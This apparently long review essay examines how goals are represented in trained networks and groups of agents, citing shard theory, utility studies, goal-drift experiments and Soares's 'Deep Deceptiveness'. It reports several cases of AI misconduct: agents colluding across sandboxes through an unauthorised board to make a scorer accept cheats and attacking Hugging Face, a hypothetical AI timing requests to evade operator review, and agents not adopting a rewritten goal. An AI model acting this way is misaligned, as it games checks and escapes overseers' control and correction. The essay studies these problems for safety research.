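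But Wentworth and Lorell assume that the system refuses any trade it does not prefer, so a gap always keeps things as they are. Thornley's agent may choose either option when there is a gap between them. It could move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, which is better than the mushroom it gave up, without filling in its missing preferences. His reply to the pressure argument therefore still holds for agents whose gaps do not block trades. This matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use gaps to make AIs that do not resist shutdown.

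Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several weak points. The members need to agree about which offers are likely, although bets like the one between Alice and Bob may help if they disagree. The argument also assumes that the members ignore the future when they trade, but not when they negotiate. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes sense if something else arranges the deal beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or the training process of a neural network. Researchers can investigate whether training has this effect by measuring how consistently language models choose.

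If nobody arranges the deal in advance, the robot's drives need a way to enforce it. For example, the tidying drive might give up its veto over charging in exchange for more time with the toys later. Something would then have to stop it from blocking charging when the battery ran low.

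## Where goals sit in trained networks and groups of agents

Wentworth and Lorell suggested that training might produce the deals that make a committee's preferences consistent. Large neural networks are a good place to test this, because nobody writes a goal stack or a utility function into them. Training adjusts millions or billions of connection strengths until the network's outputs earn more reward or match its training data better. If the network then pursues something, the goal must be somewhere in those numbers, and its developers have to look for it.

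### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values form through learning from reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes these values as influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. The theory may also apply to AI if networks learn in a similar way.

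Suppose engineers reward the household robot for putting toys in a box, always in the living room in daylight. The robot may come to be drawn to brightly coloured things on a carpet. It would then ignore a grey toy in the hall at night, and it might box a red scarf. If several shards are active at once, each favours the kind of plan that used to bring its own reward. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding. It resembles the competing drives that Maes and Muraven describe, except that no designer chose the shards or knows how many there are.

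Pope and Turner also argued that genes can't wire a fear of death directly into the brain, because the brain learns the concept of death, and the place where it forms is unpredictable. An engineer who wants to wire "keep the drawings" into a trained network has the same difficulty. Some readers objected that many human biases are heritable, so genes must have some influence on them. But genes can change how a brain learns without specifying what it learns. As a defender answered, mathematical ability is heritable too, though presumably nobody is born knowing mathematics.

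Other critics complained that most of what was true in shard theory came from older work on predictive processing and on minds made of many agents. One sympathetic reader wanted mathematics precise enough to predict how many neurons a shard occupies, or whether active shards steer behaviour away from situations that would activate competing shards. Without such predictions, almost any mixture of motives would fit the theory.

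### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside a real network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Other researchers had trained the 3.5-million-parameter network by reinforcement learning to reach cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner therefore earned nearly the same reward, so the network could not learn from training which one its designers intended.

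When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal under new conditions. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the two routes separated, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy which goal the network would pursue.

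The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The network therefore seems to have responded to how near the cheese looked, not only to the length of the walk. Shard theory predicts this kind of context-triggered influence, although predictions based on the three distances were still wrong in about one maze in six.

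The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works as a rough map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high numbers followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To find out whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

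The researchers could also redirect the network by hand. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the average probability of a correct step on the direct path to the chosen square.

| Intervention | Average probability of a correct step |
|---|---|
| Raise one number in one channel | 0.647 |
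| Raise one number in each of the 11 channels | 0.695 |
| Move the cheese itself | higher than either |

These figures are for small mazes without any cheese to compete with the edit. Even at these probabilities, the network is unlikely to reach a distant target without a wrong move, because the probabilities multiply with each step. Over ten steps, the chance is about 1% at 0.647 per step and about 3% at 0.695, though the network can recover from a wrong move and may still arrive. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Because moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, Mini and colleagues inferred that the network contained other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found.

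In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from that activity while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to. A similar edit for the corner strengthened the pull towards the corner when added, but did not weaken it when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner one at the same time produced both effects, so the two goals probably depend on partly separate mechanisms.

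Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are redundant, distributed and retargetable. The redundancy is well supported, so an engineer who disabled all 11 channels could not be sure of having removed the goal. But most of the edits seem to have changed where the network located the cheese, not how strongly it sought cheese. Subtracting the cheese activity often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Similarly, if an engineer drew an imaginary toy on the household robot's internal map, the robot might drive into the hall to fetch it, but its goal of tidying would be as strong as before.

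### Do language models have a ranking?

A language model learns from text about almost everything people want, so it could end up with thousands of unrelated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences fit a single ranking. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of events by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to get a probability for each preference.

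They then fitted a utility to every event, using a model in which utilities vary randomly around an average. If μ(x) is the average utility of *x* and σ²(x) is its variance, then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. For example, if charging has an average utility of 1, tidying has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses charging 84% of the time.

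The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of events formed preference cycles, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pairwise preference. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is some evidence that the ranking extends beyond questions with two options.

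More capable systems come closer to having a utility function, as Omohundro's pressure argument predicts, but the models had not lost resources through inconsistent trades and then repaired themselves. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' rankings also became more alike with scale, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The same data could explain much of the consistency. People rank many outcomes in roughly the same order in their writing, and a model that predicts this writing well may reproduce that order without any pressure from exploitation.

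The forced choice between A and B also doesn't show whether a model that splits its answers evenly is indifferent or has a preferential gap like the one between Thornley's egg and album. This distinction matters for the coherence theorems. Defenders of the method replied to a similar criticism that indifferent people have to pick something too, and that the statistical model records their even split correctly. That is true of indifference, but a gap produces the same split. Thornley's test of adding a small bonus to one option would separate the two cases.

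GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. These utilities show how the models rank such a change but, as the researchers point out, they do not show that the models would resist it.

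Mazeika and colleagues could estimate an event's utility from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, called a probe, and the estimates improved with scale. This is the closest these studies come to finding a central influence on a language model's motivational state. But a probe shows only that an observer can read the information. To show that the model depends on it, researchers would have to change that activity and see many different choices shift together, as happened when Allen and colleagues stimulated the thirst neurons of sated mice.

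### When the ranking does no work

If a model's utilities are goals in the ordinary sense, it should presumably work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that the models ranked outcomes consistently by showing that fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked highly and one with an outcome it ranked low.

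A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without being told what the sponsor had promised. The panel chose the entry written for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of 8,400 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

The models did have room to improve. Other changes to the prompt affected the quality of their work, as judged in the same way:

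| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome in place of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator in place of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause in place of no sponsor | 40.5% |

In the last row, the models did worse work for causes that developers would normally train them to avoid, even after the researchers removed the cases in which they openly refused. An outcome can therefore affect how well a model works, but the effect seems to come from particular learned aversions rather than a general ranking of outcomes. That fits shards better than it fits a single utility function that controls all of the model's behavior.

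The result has other possible explanations. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. People with consistent preferences also don't always vary their effort; a conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on task performance. A ranking may influence which option a model recommends but have little effect on how hard it tries. Both recommendations and effort would matter in an agent that works unsupervised for days.

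### Different tasks, different preferences

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their rankings held up under translation, rewording and irrelevant text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They asked five models the same questions, either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

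In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from better "vibes" to higher life expectancy. Switching between two writing tasks changed the choices significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. Even choices about factual traits shifted somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the group, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least.

In the other experiment, the models chose among 50 outcomes. They ranked the categories in much the same broad order across contexts, but the order within the more subjective categories changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model valued as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

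Exchange rates are fragile partly because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of *N* units of a good *X* with the formula

U(N) = a ln N + b

where *a* and *b* are constants for that good. Because of the logarithm, ten lives are worth only 2.3*a* more than one life. If *a* is the same for two regions, a change of 0.9*a* in the difference between their *b* values is enough to multiply the exchange rate by about 2.5. The finding about American and Japanese lives could thus change a great deal while the ranking of most outcomes hardly moved.

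Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances, each tied to a context, rather than the one fixed system of preferences that earlier work described. This resembles shard theory, but a system with a single goal could behave the same way. A model that aimed only to write what the user's audience expects would choose differently for Reddit and for a teacher, so its values would look inconsistent to a researcher who compared the choices. Similarly, the household robot puts a toy in the box during the day and on the child's pillow at bedtime, and both choices may serve the family equally well. The experiment does show that researchers cannot read a model's values from one neutral questionnaire and assume that they will hold in deployment. The neutral questions were themselves slanted, and moved all five models' country rankings towards the Global North.

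Models' preferences about time look even less stable. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum months later, and found that GPT-4o discounted delayed money along a smooth curve similar to the human one. However, their main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models showed an extreme and inconsistent preference for immediate rewards when questions went beyond a standard questionnaire, and concludes that they lack the stable preferences of human discounting.

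*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences predicted later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. An engineer who wants to know what the household robot pursues should therefore rely more on what it does when its battery charge is uncertain than on its answers to a survey.

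### Systematic and random failures

A system without a stable goal might do harm by accident, while one with a stable wrong goal might do harm persistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more typical of language models. They used a standard way of dividing errors:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the system always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

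Imagine three robots that try to park exactly on a charging plate:

| Robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 cm to the left | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm to the left or right, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 cm or 14 cm to the left, equally often | 64 | 36 | 0.36 |

All three have the same average squared error, 100, but the first's error comes from having, in effect, the wrong target, and the second's comes from failing to hit the right one.

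Hägele and colleagues gave models science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Difficulty explains part of this, since hard questions require more reasoning. But even among attempts at the same question, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, while accuracy was similar.

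As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias (systematic error) and less variance (random error), but bias fell much faster, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

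Averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. If the third robot could average four attempts, its variance would drop from 36 to 9, but its squared bias would still be 64. Loosemore's weak constraints had the same limit when they shared errors. A robot also can't average four attempts at carrying a vase downstairs, because the first attempt may break the vase.

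Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results support this only for tasks in which the training target was right. They note that if developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system may become better at pursuing it, and the resulting bias could account for most of the error.

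Behaviour can also vary while the goal stays the same. A robot whose goal is to get rid of a child's drawings might put them in the kitchen bin on Monday, the recycling on Tuesday and the fireplace on Wednesday. A researcher who measured where the drawings ended up would find high variance, though the goal had not changed.

These results and Mazeika's can both be true, though they appear to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many answers to short questions, and their statistical model allows for random variation in each answer. An AI model that prefers charging to tidying 84% of the time has a clear ranking, but in a task with ten independent choices of this kind, it will go against that ranking at least once in 82% of attempts. A system can therefore have consistent preferences on average and still behave erratically over a long task.

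### A shared aim among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, many AI agents pursued the same unwanted aim for days. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of three investigators who spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

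OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep programs apart. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents nevertheless used an unauthorised message board. An article on the report, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, says that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 per agent, and that 700 agents took part in the attack.

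The shared aim grew out of the evaluation, in which a program called the scorer decided whether an agent had succeeded. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation, and that they then spent days working together to make the scorer accept cheats. According to noze, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, to try to understand how the scorer worked.

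Each aim in this sequence is a means to the one before it. An agent that has to pass a test needs a good score, an agent that cheats for its score needs the scorer to accept the cheat, and knowing how the scorer works helps with that. By the end, hundreds of agents were working on something the test's designers had never asked for. Wang predicted that derived goals would become detached from their parent goals in this way, but here the derived goal still served a high score. It no longer served the score's purpose, which was to measure the agents' ability.

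The message board served some of the functions that Brown assigned to a central goal store in 1999. An agent could read what others were attempting and join in, so the errand no longer depended on any one agent. But OpenAI could not use the board to end the errand everywhere with one deletion.

One of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident in a Planned Obsolescence post, and a reader of the post offered a simpler explanation. Perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This fits the motive that the investigators reconstructed and doesn't require a hidden goal of attacking companies. It also suggests why the agents agreed so readily. They faced the same test and scorer, and if they ran on the same or similar models, they would have tended to see the same opportunities.

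About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack. At least one declined because it considered another agent's actions malicious. It is unclear whether the others also objected or were busy with something else.

The evidence about the agents' motives is limited because it comes mainly from what they wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. OpenAI also redacted parts of the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Some outside critics thought OpenAI's conditions of access were too restrictive for an independent inquiry.

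The incident is a counterexample to *The Hot Mess of AI* because the agents did not fail randomly but coordinated for days on an aim that their designers did not want. However, the scorer rewarded something other than what OpenAI meant to measure, and Hägele and colleagues had already said that systematic error might dominate when rewards are badly specified. One incident also cannot establish how often either kind of failure occurs.

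*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that each lack it but have complementary skills. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Because testing each agent separately could miss the group's general intelligence, the paper proposes treating groups as a safety problem in their own right. It suggests placing agents in virtual economies, partly or wholly closed off from the outside world, where market rules govern what agents exchange. Audits, reputations and human oversight would limit the group's collective risks.

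The Hugging Face incident supports the concern about groups more than it supports the patchwork hypothesis, since it shows that agents can coordinate but not that together they amount to a general intelligence. It also shows a difficulty with the proposed remedy, because market rules and audits apply to exchanges the designers know about, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no exchanges at all.

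## Reading, preserving and correcting a distributed goal

People who run an AI have to find out what goal it is pursuing, keep that goal from changing as the AI learns, and correct it if it is wrong. An engineer can read and edit the entries in a goal stack, whereas a network of weak constraints has no such entries. But the entries help only while the household robot's behaviour follows them, and learning can make the robot stop following them without changing the entries.

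### How learning changes a goal

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes how goals could change in an AGI whose motivation works like a mammal's. Such a system learns by reinforcement, and anything that reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding in its own right, which is how people come to want money.

Suppose the family thanks the household robot whenever the robot finishes tidying, and thanks count as a reward of 1. Each evening the robot updates the value it assigns to a bare floor, moving that value a tenth of the way towards 1.

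1. After 20 evenings, a bare floor is worth 0.88 to the robot.
2. The robot learns that the floor ends up bare on 80% of the evenings when the children play elsewhere. Keeping them out of the room is now worth 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70.
3. The family stops thanking the robot. If a bare floor were only a forecast of thanks, its value would drop to 0.31 after ten more evenings. But the bare floor has become a reward itself, so its value stays at 0.88 and the robot keeps shooing the children out.

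Herd and colleagues call this motivation drift. It resembles the goal alienation that Wang accepts in NARS, and it happens without anyone editing a goal.

Hard-wiring the goal stops motivation drift, because the designer allows nothing else to become rewarding and the agent works out the whole chain from action to goal every time. But the agent is still exposed to representation drift, in which the goal stays the same while the agent's understanding of its terms changes. For example, someone who protects pets will start protecting cows if they decide that cows are pets. An AI told to make people happy might begin in conventional ways, then conclude from a better understanding of happiness that it should give them heroin by force. Telling the AI to check with the programmers first has the same weakness, because the AI also has to interpret that instruction.

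Herd and colleagues suggest that people cope with representation drift because they are prone to motivation drift. A Christian who loses their faith, for example, may keep helping the poor because they have come to value it for its own sake. Hard-wiring the goal removes this protection against representation drift, whereas Loosemore's weak constraints would extend it to far more concepts.

An agent that can modify itself might also tamper with its own rewards. If the household robot chooses whatever brings the most future reward, it has reason to set its reward signal to the maximum and leave the toys on the floor. If it instead predicts how the room will look after the change and judges that outcome by its present goal, it will reject the plan because the toys will still be on the floor. Judging every option this way takes far more computation than relying on learned values, so Herd and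 colleagues consider a compromise in which learned values guide the agent's thoughts but it makes a full prediction before it acts. Even then, the designer has to define the goal so that the robot can't satisfy it by feeding its camera a video of a tidy room.

| Risk | Hard-wired goal | Brain-like motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Means turn into ends | removed | high |
| The goal's meaning shifts | possibly catastrophic | much lower |
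| The agent tampers with its rewards or perceptions | lower | high |

These ratings come from reasoning, not experiments, and Herd and colleagues do not claim to know which design is safer. They see attractions in the brain-like design, partly because they expect engineers could build it sooner. They also think most people would use nearly unlimited power to improve others' lives.

Goertzel trusts human motivation less. He points out that people often abuse power when nobody oversees them, and that human-like motives might work unpredictably in a mind without a human body or childhood. He recommends giving an AGI one or more explicit top goals and having it derive subgoals and devote a large share of its activity, though not necessarily all, to pursuing the top goals. One top goal should be to understand the others better. To keep the top goals stable, he would embed each in a network of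 related concepts.

This mixture is sensible because the hierarchy limits motivation drift and the network gives some protection against a change in any one concept. But the hierarchy does not protect against a shift in the whole network, which Goertzel had worried about in 2002. Yudkowsky objected at the time to treating such changes as drift. He argued that a self-improving mind makes choices, and that anyone who sees only random movement will overlook the forces that steer it. An AI could notice that its idea of Friendliness was changing and resist, but it would judge the change by the standard it had by then, and Goertzel's worry was that this standard might have shifted too.

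### Drift in language-model agents

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI to test, but researchers have measured goal drift in language-model agents. These agents have a written goal in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The record of everything they have read and done since can also influence their next action.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage the investments of an imaginary firm. Each agent's system prompt set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news stories and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change. The main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget an agent invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks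 without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2.

When the prompt stated only the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the agent was also told, in a few extra sentences, that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

The agents had more trouble returning to a goal after pursuing another one. In these tests, their instructions were to make profits until they met a certain condition and then to cut emissions. Longer profit-making phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on target after 64. The agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

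To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text. Drift grew with the number of these replies, as if the agent were continuing the pattern of its own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The models' connection strengths never changed, so this drift is a different process from the learning that Herd and colleagues describe.

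Newer models did much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then gave other models a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

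In a similar test that began with a temporary goal, most models recognised that the goal had changed and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the old stocks. An agent that starts with $80 million in the wrong stocks and puts $2 million into the right ones each quarter will still have 80% of its money in the wrong stocks after ten quarters. The prompt explicitly required agents to use their whole budget, including stocks they already held. With a vaguer prompt, GPT-5-mini also fell short, so some apparent drift may come from misreading the instructions.

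Menon and colleagues also had agents rank patients in a hospital queue. Most agents recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift in this task, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments. A goal's stability therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Both studies gave agents only two goals to choose between.

### Changing a goal that is wrong

A stable goal is useful only if it is the right one. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents would accept a new goal by having each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewriting the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. They did not announce the change, and the agent now received messages in favor of profit.

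| Model | Resists pressure | Recovers from inherited drift | Adopts the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | yes | partly | usually |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | yes | no | yes |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | no | no |

The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also consistently failed to adopt the new goal. An engineer who read its prompt would have seen an instruction to cut emissions while the agent went on investing for profit. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that failed had overlooked the change or deliberately stuck to their earlier course. In either case, the written goal was easy to read and edit but no longer drove the models' behaviour.

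GPT-5.1 shows the advantage of a dedicated place for goals. It ignored arguments for a different goal in emails and news, but followed a new goal in the system prompt. A system like this can be both stable and correctable because it treats changes differently depending on their source. This success is limited, since the agents had no apparent reason to protect their old goal. Yudkowsky's AI with three supergoals had such a reason and would have blocked the edit.

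Stability is harder to separate from resistance to correction when goals have no dedicated place. In the earlier example, 100 links of −0.02 stopped the robot from throwing out a drawing, against a bias of 1. Suppose the network has learned to protect old takeaway menus in the same way, and the family wants them gone. If the engineer deletes 40 links, the net input is 1 − 60 × 0.02 = −0.2, and the robot still keeps every menu. She has to delete 51, the same number that would have to fail by accident before the robot threw out a drawing.

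The first 50 deletions change nothing she can see, so she may reasonably conclude that she has found the wrong links. If the robot also learns from its own behaviour, each menu it keeps becomes another example of something worth keeping, and the surviving links can help restore the deleted ones. This is the regenerating goal that Yudkowsky praised in 1999. Nothing in the network distinguishes a correction from a fault, so it reverses both. Goertzel's embedded top goals could behave similarly. He noted that the surrounding concepts might have much the same influence even after someone removed the goal, and he counted this as resilience.

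The engineer could instead retrain the robot on hundreds of discarded menus, which would weaken all the links at once. Weakening each from −0.02 to −0.009 would be enough. But misleading experience could weaken the links that protect drawings in the same way, so keeping such a goal both stable and correctable requires controlling what the system learns from.

Alternatively, she could add one link of +1.1 in favour of throwing out menus, which would outweigh the other hundred. That would be quick and easy to reverse, but it would also be a dedicated rule, with the single point of failure that Loosemore wanted to avoid.

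### Reading a goal that no part contains

An engineer has to know what an agent's goal is before correcting it, and could start by asking the agent. At the end of the tests that combined a temporary goal with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goal. The answers matched the agents' behaviour well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in most runs.

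The newer models' statements were less informative. In Menon and colleagues' tests, several models identified the correct goal but failed to carry it out, so an engineer relying on their statements would have missed the drift. This does not necessarily mean the models were hiding anything, because a language model can correctly repeat the goal in its prompt even when its earlier actions influence its next action more.

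She could also inspect the components one at a time. Suppose one of the robot's components moves anything that nobody has touched for a week into a box by the door, and another empties that box into the recycling every Thursday. Neither contains any information about drawings, and each is harmless alone, but together they throw out the children's drawings. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a composite system's motivations depend on how its parts are organised as well as on the motivations of each part. In this case, the engineer could save the drawings by moving the box.

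Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that the same thing could happen inside a single mind. He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any line of thought that leads towards deception. Unusually long instructions cause delays because the operators stop to review them.

The AI can't think about the operators' review, because such thoughts are too close to deception. It knows only that long instructions cause delays, and it calculates a small risk that the next set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. Its attempts to investigate keep stalling. A general routine for stalled reasoning then translates the problem into an abstract network, in which the operators are points and their tendency to check carefully is a set of numbers. A search of this network finds a solution, which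 is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first.

The AI found a way to evade its operators without triggering its safeguard against deception. It simplified the problem, translated it and searched for a solution, and each of these steps is useful and harmless. The safeguard had never applied to abstract networks, and extending it to them might make the AI worse at strategy games or routing data.

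Soares calls the story fanciful, and it is evidence only of what could happen. He argues that avoiding review really would help the AI with its task, and that a mind good at finding useful facts will have many ways to discover this. Developers can train the AI to avoid the obvious ones, but stopping it from combining its skills in new ways would cripple it. He sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI whose aims deception would not actually advance, or understand its thinking well enough to catch harmful combinations as they form.

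Mark Xu, a researcher who read a draft, asked why the AI would take such an elaborate route when a more mundane one should be easier to find. Soares accepted that this was a fair question. Another reader gave a stronger reply, pointing out that the AI in the story uses its intelligence only for its laboratory work, while its honesty is just a set of blocked thoughts. If the AI wanted to be honest as much as it wanted to finish the work, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to find and remove them.

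This seems right about the safeguard's weakness, because the rest of the mind works around a separate mechanism that only blocks thoughts, while a motive can draw on everything the mind knows. But the reader admitted that nobody knows how to instil such a motive reliably. Another reader found the proposed AI more frightening, because it might consider its operators' objection, disagree and keep doing what it thought was helpful.

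In *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, Jose gives a real example of deception without deceptive thoughts. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and start again afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began to speed up at random, so some passed.

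Inspecting the organisms' thoughts could not have helped, because they had none. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring reproduction in the main environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors. This matches Soares's first solution, because fast organisms no longer gained an advantage by passing the test.

Jose doubts that monitoring outcomes would be enough for a powerful AI, because people might notice the harm too late to stop it. He proposes finding the structures inside the AI that represent its objectives and steering them towards a specific target, which would include not deceiving people. He expects this to be difficult. The proposal also assumes that the AI has objectives in a form that somebody can locate, and the two components that threw out the drawings had no such objectives. A rule that the household robot must ask before anything leaves the house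 would work whichever components had filled the box, but it would prevent only the harms that somebody had thought of.

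## When a distributed system still has a goal-governing mechanism

The robot with the box by the door gets rid of drawings, although no part of it has a goal about drawings. Whether its two components count as a goal-governing mechanism depends on what the phrase means. Loosemore's terminology raises the same problem on a larger scale, because he used "motivation and goal management system" for both logical AIs and his own weak-constraint design.

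People could mean at least four things by saying that a system has such a mechanism:

- Representation: the system stores its goals and consults them when it acts.
- Control: someone can redirect all of the system's behaviour by altering one limited part.
- Process: something generates, weighs, selects, maintains and drops goals, however many parts this takes.
- Prediction: ascribing a goal to the system is the best way to predict what it will do.

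The robot's two components fail the representation test. They do better on prediction, since assuming that the robot wants the drawings gone usually predicts where they end up. But the rule "it discards whatever nobody has touched for a week" predicts this equally well, and also predicts what happens to the takeaway menus.

### Goals that a system consults

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict version of the representation test. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it works internally, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the only search took place when a person designed it, so the cap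 has a purpose given by its designer but no goal of its own.

An observer could still infer an objective from a bottle cap's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, and note that a bottle cap's behavioural objective may be simply to behave like a bottle cap.

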